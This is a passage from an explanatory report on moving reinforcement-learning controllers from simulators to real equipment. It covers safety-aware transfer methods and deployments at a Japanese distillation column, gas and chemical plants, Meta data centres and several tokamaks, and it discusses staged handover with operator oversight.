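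A correction to the simulator that is accurate for one step may still lead to large errors over many steps. Suppose a deviation shrinks to 98 per cent of its value at each step on the plant, but to 99 per cent in the corrected simulator. After 100 steps, 13 per cent of the deviation remains on the plant and 37 per cent in the simulator. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026), on power grids, therefore also trains the correction on longer simulated runs, in which each prediction starts from the previous one.

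Another weakness, according to *World Translation* (2026), is that most residual methods assume past observations reveal every hidden factor that matters. If a chiller plant's setpoint never moves, for example, the readings may not show how dirty the chiller is.

### Neural fidelity calibration

Yu and Liu (2025), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, estimate parameters and residual errors together while a robot is operating. They first train a network on a million simulated recordings of two seconds each, with varied physical parameters and simulator errors. The network learns to infer which combinations could have produced a given recording. The robot then operates in a loop:

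1. A detector compares the latest two seconds with a recording of normal operation.
2. If the two differ too much, the network proposes many combinations of parameters and errors that could explain the latest recording.
3. The program sets up a parallel simulator for each combination and trains the policy in all of them, which takes 0.2 seconds.
4. The robot continues with the updated policy.

If the proposed combinations differ too much, the policy may learn almost nothing in the short time available. A second learned policy therefore controls how far each simulator can deviate from the average estimate.

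Yu and Liu tested the method on a real wheeled robot with a broken front-left axle. From recordings on snow, the network correctly inferred that this wheel was spinning freely. They gave each method 27 attempts at a figure-eight course on rough ground such as mud, snow and wet grass.

| Method | Success on rough ground |
|---|---|
| Further training on real data only | 26% |
| Refitted physical parameters | 52% |
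| Refitted parameters and residual errors | 70% |

The full method completed 12 more runs than training on real data alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It completed only five more than refitting parameters, which could easily be chance. But including the residual errors improved the results in all ten settings in simulated tests on five types of robot. On flat laboratory floors, every method completed every run.

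The method is less suited to slow changes, such as a chiller fouling over months, because consecutive recordings look almost the same. Yu and Liu also warn that a short recording may not identify the parameters uniquely. The robot collects 50 records in two seconds, but a chiller plant with five-minute steps needs more than four hours to collect as many. The policy also adapts only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for a turbine.

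### Learning about danger in a simulator

In 2016, AI safety researchers proposed that a learning system could find out about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) turned this idea into a two-stage task. The controller first trains in several sandbox environments, where a catastrophe does not end the run. It then must adapt to a safety-critical environment, usually unlike the sandboxes, where a catastrophe ends the run immediately. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of failure, and uses it to restrict the policy's actions during fine-tuning. The method also worked when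 the friction and masses of a simulated walking robot varied, but the paper left transfer to a real robot for future work.

Later work has tested this kind of caution on real machines. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from domain randomisation. Averaging the safety cost over the randomised simulators can underestimate the real cost, so the method adds a penalty wherever the simulators predict different next states.

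Suppose the effect of the setpoint is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in three versions of the small chiller simulator, and the water is 1 degree too warm.

| Action | Predicted next excess | Variance (penalty before scaling) |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.01 |
| u = −2 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.6 | 0.25 |

The second action is five times as large, but its penalty is 25 times as large, so the policy learns to avoid large moves unless they bring a considerable benefit. As and colleagues report that policies trained this way met their safety constraints on two real robots without further training. Their proof assumes that the mismatch between the simulators and the real system is bounded and that the penalty's scaling factor is large enough. Engineers cannot calculate that factor exactly without data from the real system. The penalty can also keep the policy away from states that are safe and productive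 but hard to simulate. SOOPER, the race-car algorithm described earlier, may still reach such states because it keeps exploring on the real machine.

### If the simulator misses a hazard

These methods do not help with a hazard that every version of the simulator omits. If all the versions leave out a reactor's side reaction at 95°C, they will all predict that 96°C is harmless, so the penalty for disagreement will be small. A safety critic will also learn to predict a low risk. If production is higher at 96°C, the policy will run the reactor at that temperature.

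*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) considers a robot that learns in an isolated space and then has to work near people. The robot may use higher torques only after it has behaved safely enough in the new environment. Low torque can reduce the harm even from unforeseen hazards. On a plant, engineers can similarly begin with narrow setpoint ranges and slow changes, then gradually relax both limits. However, safe operation within narrow limits does not rule out a hazard just beyond them. For example, the reactor in an earlier section recovered from a 5-degree rise but ran away after a 15-degree rise.

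Engineers can also evaluate a new policy before running it on the plant. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with records from the existing safe controller, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than that controller does. Suppose the existing controller takes action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, while the new policy would take each half the time. Each record of B then counts five times, and each record of A counts 0.56 times. If the average safety cost is 0.01 for A and 0.20 for B, the new policy's expected safety cost is the weighted average, 0.105.

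As records arrive, the program calculates an upper confidence limit on this cost and approves the policy only if the limit is low enough. The tests share a fixed total error probability, so the probability of ever approving an unsafe policy stays below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent, however many updates there are. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, although its policies may need more plant data to pass. Tangri and Calliess report supporting results from three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

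The test works only if the existing controller sometimes takes the actions that the new policy would take. A fixed rule such as u = −0.4x never does, so engineers would have to add random variations, which is a form of exploration. The weights also multiply from step to step, so five B actions in a row would count 3,125 times. In practice, the new policy has to stay close to the old one.

Checking a limit on rare damage takes a lot of data. Suppose damage is scored as 1, the permitted average score is 0.01 and the weights go up to 5. Even with one decision per run and no damage, a test with a 1 per cent error level needs about 2,300 runs, which would take more than six years at one run a day. The test can therefore check frequent, minor violations much sooner than rare, serious ones.

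## How have real installations moved from simulator to live control?

Several companies and laboratories have trained a controller in a simulator and then let it run real equipment. On slow plants, they have mostly handed over control in steps, often starting by having the controller recommend actions to the operators. In fusion experiments, nobody could approve each action in time, so the learned controller took over directly, but only for short periods.

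### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The most fully described industrial case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the column until April 2022, when it sold that business, which became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which sells industrial control systems, supplied the controller. The published accounts come from these companies or from coverage that Yokogawa paid for, including Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

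Two valves affect the liquid level in the column and how much waste heat the column uses in place of steam. Rain or snow can change the air temperature suddenly and upset the column. Neither PID nor model-based control had worked for automating the valves, so operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes. ENEOS chose this task because it still needed so much manual work, and did not change the control loops that already worked well.

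Yokogawa had developed the learning algorithm, called FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Before the project, it had tested the algorithm on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. The work at Yokkaichi began in August 2020 with a simulator of the column. The simulator was based on the plant's design information, according to Yokogawa (2022), and also on actual plant data, according to Control Global. The algorithm learned its policy entirely in this simulator.

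Engineers then used past operating data to check whether the policy was stable and what it did when the plant had problems. On live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. If they could not explain the policy's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

For six months, the controller ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommendation, and when they accepted a valve setting, they typed it into the plant's control system. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500.

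Advisory mode can also produce better data than ordinary operation. If operators sometimes follow their own rule and sometimes the controller's, the records contain variation that a single rule would not produce. However, they don't show how the plant would have responded to recommendations that operators rejected, so some actions reach the plant for the first time in closed loop.

The closed-loop test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. During the 35 days (840 hours), no operator took over and the column made no off-specification product.

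The operators were still nervous during the test. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, even after it had advised them for six months.

### Steam savings and four years of use

The controller resumed work after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C between seasons. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the steam used to maintain the liquid level fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The figure does not cover the rest of the plant's steam use.

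The comparison at Yokkaichi is also weaker than the one at the two chiller plants, where the old and new controllers alternated daily. The companies compared the new controller with past manual operation and do not explain how they allowed for differences in weather or feedstock. Such differences could change the exact figure, but they would have to be large to account for most of the 40 per cent saving.

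ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. In 2026, the company's production technology manager said the controller had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model.

The policy may have changed during those years. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, but its later customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The staff were also working on another version to hold the liquid level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5 per cent. They planned to return to the current model if the new one failed.

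### What a trouble-free record can prove

If every day has the same independent probability p of trouble, the probability of 35 trouble-free days is (1 − p)^35. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 8.2 per cent, so after 35 trouble-free days an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 8.2 per cent. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trouble-free days and gives 8.6 per cent.

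| Trouble-free record | Upper limit on the daily failure rate (95% confidence) | Average time between failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 8.2% | 12 days |
| 1 year | 0.82% | 4 months |
| 4 years | 0.20% | 16 months |
| 30 years | 0.027% | 10 years |

The 35-day test therefore cannot rule out that the controller causes trouble every two weeks on average. Even four full years could not show that trouble occurs less than once in ten years. The four years at Yokkaichi also include shutdowns and at least one change of model if the customer story is right, so the upper limit on the trouble rate for the present version is higher than the one in the table.

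Counting individual adjustments instead of days gives the same upper limit on the daily failure rate. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, 35 days contain 3,360 adjustments, which puts the upper limit at about 0.09 per cent per adjustment. At 96 adjustments a day, that is again 8.2 per cent a day.

Weather and feedstock persist from one day to the next, so days of real operation are not independent. Thirty-five winter days provide almost no evidence about a fault that appears only in hot weather. The year-long run added more evidence than its length alone suggests because it covered both summer and winter, daily changes in feedstock and a restart after maintenance.

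The Yokkaichi record counts only manual takeovers and off-specification product as trouble, and both can occur long before any damage. A low rate of these events is reassuring, but it reflects the limits, interlocks and operators as well as the controller. If the fixed rules had blocked a harmful valve setting every day, the record would look the same. The companies do not report how often the rules took effect. That count would be better evidence about the policy than the absence of takeovers, and engineers would need it before relaxing any limit.

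Selective publicity can make such records look even better. Suppose ten plants each try a controller that has a 5 per cent chance of trouble per day. Each plant has a 17 per cent chance of running for 35 days without trouble, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 84 per cent. If plants publicise only successful trials, readers will see a perfect record even though the method is mediocre.

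### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers there run the acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solution to absorb acidic gases. Steam then heats the solution to release the gases so that the plant can reuse the solution.

Yokogawa (2025) reports that it first built a simulator, trained the controllers in it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use that system's safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and how the controllers behaved near operating limits.

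The companies introduced the system in three phases, adding sections of the process until the controllers ran its core. Phasing limits how much of the plant a bad policy can upset at first, but each addition makes the tests of earlier sections partly outdated. A controller that worked well beside a conventionally controlled section may behave differently when another learned controller takes over that section and varies the flow or temperature coming from it. The engineers therefore need to recheck the earlier sections after each addition.

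In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, with far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa called these results preliminary and was still evaluating the system in detail. An Aramco executive quoted in its announcement mentions efficiency but gives no figures. The savings are harder to judge than those at Yokkaichi because the length of the test and the basis for comparison are not given.

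### Evonik's operators keep the final decision

Evonik Oxeno, a German maker of chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses simulation to advise its operators at Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing reports that its engineers ran more than a million process simulations in advance. They used the results to build hybrid models that combine machine learning with the physics and chemistry of the process. The original simulations were too slow for daily use, but the hybrid models produce suggested operating conditions within seconds.

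A million simulations are enough to try every combination of ten values for each of six variables, and these can include conditions that no operator would try on the plant.

One application is a distillation process that separates 1-butene from a mixed feed. After operators got a dashboard showing the model's advice in late 2024, daily steam use fell by an average of 6 per cent while the product stayed within its limits, though other changes at the plant could have contributed. The operators still review each recommendation before adjusting anything, but Evonik is developing a way to send results to the control system automatically.

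Evonik is equally cautious in a separate project in Singapore on catalyst life. Evonik and Imubit (2026) describe a pilot in which models fitted to plant data only advise operators and engineers. The companies will also establish performance baselines during the pilot, and Evonik will review the results before deciding on any further use.

Having the controller only advise operators can be a sensible final stage when settings change just a few times a day. It suits the Yokkaichi column less well, because adjusting two valves every 15 minutes requires 192 settings a day. Operators would have had to enter every one, and the project aimed partly to reduce that work.

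### Meta's data centres

Meta gave its simulator-trained policy direct control of one setting, the amount of air the supply fans deliver. Many of Meta's data centres use outside air to cool their servers. Delivering less air saves fan energy and, in hot or dry weather, the water used to cool or humidify the air, but too little air lets the servers overheat.

Meta (2022) describes a simulator based on the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Engineers tested it under extreme conditions using a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the temperature fell to −19°C. They gave the simulator the starting conditions, followed by 15 days of outdoor conditions, server load and setpoints. It predicted the supply-air temperature with an average error of 0.3°C. On 24 random dates in the same year, the average error was 0.7°C.

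The error in the storm was probably small partly because a controller held this temperature near its setpoint in both the real building and the simulated one. Such feedback can hide errors in the simulator. The simulator also predicted how the controller mixed hot and cold air as its command moved between 15 and 100 per cent. This is better evidence, because it shows that the simulated building needed about the same correction as the real one. However, the learned policy changes the airflow, and the replay used the recorded airflow, so it could not test how the building would respond to a different one.

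Meta used historical records from thousands of sensors to train the policy. Starting from a recorded state, the program tried different airflow settings in the simulator, kept those with the highest reward and trained the policy to choose similar ones. Meta also trained the policy on simulated conditions that had not yet occurred.

The policy began controlling airflow in one region in 2021. Over the next couple of years, fan energy fell by an average of 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. If fan power rises with the cube of airflow, a 20 per cent energy saving requires only about 7 per cent less airflow. The policy could therefore save this much energy while staying close to ordinary operation, where a simulator is easiest to check.

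Zhan and colleagues, who trained their cooling controller on logs, argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* that policies learned in simulators are hardly deployable in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but Meta had detailed building data and controlled one kind of setpoint, whereas Zhan and colleagues had to coordinate up to 11 cooling units in a room.

### Direct transfer to a tokamak

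In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained control policies in a simulator and ran them on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further adjustment. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to split into charged particles. The policies adjusted the voltages on the magnetic coils to keep the plasma in the right place and shape. This is the strongest early case of direct transfer, because the policies controlled a fast, unstable system and the researchers published detailed measurements.

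Their most stretched plasma had a vertical instability with a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At that rate, a small uncorrected displacement grows about fourfold every millisecond, which is too fast for an operator to review a recommendation. The policy acted 10,000 times a second, so a displacement could grow by only about 15 per cent between actions, compared with growth of 80 per cent per step in BurnSim at fuel 0.90.

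The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and surrounding metal, and the balance of magnetic force and pressure that determines the plasma's shape. It described the plasma's internal profiles with a few parameters instead of calculating how heat and current spread. The researchers applied domain randomisation to the uncertain parameters, within ranges taken from earlier experiments, and did not give the policy their values. The simulator also included measurement noise, delays and voltage offsets.

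The researchers kept the policy away from conditions that were still poorly modelled by changing the reward or by ending the simulated run with a large penalty. They used the same methods to enforce operating limits. For example, a coil's power supply could get stuck when its current changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage. The researchers lowered the reward for currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage and pass through zero quickly.

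This method, called learned-region avoidance, needs no accurate simulation of the avoided states. But it works only for weaknesses that engineers already know about. It also makes the policy less likely to steer the plant into a region but doesn't physically prevent the plant from entering it.

Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 simulators in parallel. The policy explored by drawing each coil command from a probability distribution. On the real machine, the researchers removed this randomness by always using the average command.

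Each experiment began under a conventional controller, which formed the plasma and held it steady. At a set time, the learned policy took over all 19 control coils, using magnetic and current measurements. In the main demonstration, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, compared with a target accuracy of 2 centimetres. The policy also moved the plasma, changed its current and returned it to a state that allowed a safe shutdown. In another experiment, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

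The transfer was imperfect, with some quantities settling slightly away from their targets, and the demonstrations lasted about a second or less. A tokamak starts each experiment with a new plasma, while a distillation column has to keep running from whatever state the last action produced.

### Fusion results in 2025 and 2026

On DIII-D, a medium-sized tokamak in San Diego, a similar controller met conditions outside its training range. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a simulator that also models heat inside the plasma. They tested their policies at the end of other experiments so that a failure would not spoil the main research.

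In the first test, a conventional fast controller continued to stabilise the plasma's vertical position. In the next test, the researchers let the learned controller run for 3 seconds instead of half a second, which was longer than any training run. They also switched off the fast controller during the experiment, and control quality did not change.

The learned controller kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The real plasma had more heating than the reference case, and the policy produced 15 per cent less total coil current. Across the first set of tests, errors in shape and position grew as the pressure rose. In the training simulations, the plasma mostly cooled during each run, so the policies were trained less on strong, continuous heating.

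For the second set of tests, the researchers changed the simulations to use temperature and density profiles from real measurements, scaled up or down by a random factor and held constant through each run. The new policies kept the average shape error within about 1.5 centimetres, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the position. The point near the edge where the magnetic boundary crosses itself was still about 4 centimetres too high or too low in most cases, a known weakness that arose because training had not controlled the distribution of current there.

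The first policies worked on their first discharge without retuning, but they were not accurate in every condition. Tests at higher pressure showed which part of the simulation to change. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future fusion power plant should treat any state outside the training range as a failure and activate its protection systems.

*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) studied how to end a discharge. In a predict-first experiment, researchers state the expected result before they run the machine, so they cannot adjust the model afterwards to fit the result.

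*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports another transfer to a real machine. Its simulator combined physical equations with reconstructions of earlier discharges. Before the real experiments, the researchers compared the learned controller with the existing PID controller and a model-based one, under the same simulated delays, noise and coil limits. The learned controller followed the target about as accurately as the PID controller and demanded less from the coils. Adding a correction based on the error accumulated over time made it more robust to differences between the simulator and the machine. Such a correction could also reduce steady errors like those on TCV.

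*Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one policy for many plasma shapes on China's HL-3 tokamak, but validated it only in simulation. Particle accelerators also need fast control. Anzalone finds that some learned policies already run on real accelerators, but still lists transfer from simulators as an open problem.

### Stages, evidence and reasons to go back

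No project went through every stage in the next table. The evidence in the third column comes mostly from the cases above. Only ENEOS published an explicit rule for going back, so most of the last column is inferred from problems the projects met or could have met.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator check | Nothing | Correct predictions for past events left out of the calibration | Wrong response to an action, or errors larger than the safety margin |
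| Training and stress tests | Act in the simulator | Stable behaviour under disturbances and near limits; results at least as good as the existing controller's | Success depends on a poorly modelled state |
| Past and live data | Calculate actions that nobody applies | Sensible choices during past problems; approval from experienced operators | Actions that engineers cannot explain |
| Advisory mode | Recommend actions | Plant responses that match predictions; a measurable benefit; few rejected recommendations | Unclear benefit, or repeated rejections for the same reason |
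| Limited closed loop | Act within narrow limits, for a short time or in one section | No takeovers or quality problems; few actions blocked by the limits | A takeover, an error that grows with load, or a state outside the training range |
| Routine use | Act within approved limits | Stable results across seasons, feedstocks and restarts | A new policy version, changed equipment or a drop in performance |

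*LC-Opt* (2025), which concerns liquid cooling for supercomputers, proposes testing policies on a smaller physical cooling system after simulation and before they receive live data. This could expose faulty sensors, delays or communication problems without risk to the main installation. The next stage would be a "shadow mode", in which the controller receives live data and the software logs its decisions without carrying them out. The controller in the hotel described earlier is already at this stage.

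As at the hotel, engineers can spot strange choices in shadow mode but cannot tell whether the proposed actions would have worked. In advisory mode, the accepted actions affect the plant, so engineers can compare the result with the simulator's prediction.

How far back a project should go depends on the fault. If the plant responds differently from the simulator, the engineers need to correct the simulator and retrain the policy, as the DIII-D team did. If the simulator is accurate but the policy takes actions nobody can justify, they may need to change only the reward or the training conditions. After a major repair, running the unchanged policy in advisory mode for a period may be enough to check that it still suits the plant.

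Time alone is a poor criterion for moving to the next stage. Six months in advisory mode can miss the hottest or coldest part of the year, and a calm month may contain no serious disturbance. Engineers can instead list the conditions that must occur before the controller advances, such as a cold spell, a change of feedstock and a restart. At Yokkaichi, the project took 18 months up to the end of the closed-loop test, which lasted 35 days.

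### Exploration after the handover

None of these projects reports that its controller explored deliberately once it was running the plant. Degrave and colleagues removed the random part of their policy before the experiments. They note that data from the machine could improve a policy further, but they did not use it for that. Meta's program explored in the simulator, and Evonik's operators apply only advice they have reviewed. Yokogawa says its controllers can handle some unfamiliar situations, but a trained policy can do that without trying new actions in order to learn.

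The companies may have made small exploratory changes without mentioning them in a press release, but the improvements they describe came from engineers who studied the results and prepared a new version. Google's cooling trials are the exception, because the controller had no simulator to learn in and itself explored on the live plant.

A fixed policy still produces new data, especially if it runs the equipment in ways that operators never did. But these data have the same weakness as the old operating logs because they come from a single fixed rule. After another four years of running the controller at Yokkaichi, engineers might still not know how much more steam a different policy could save.
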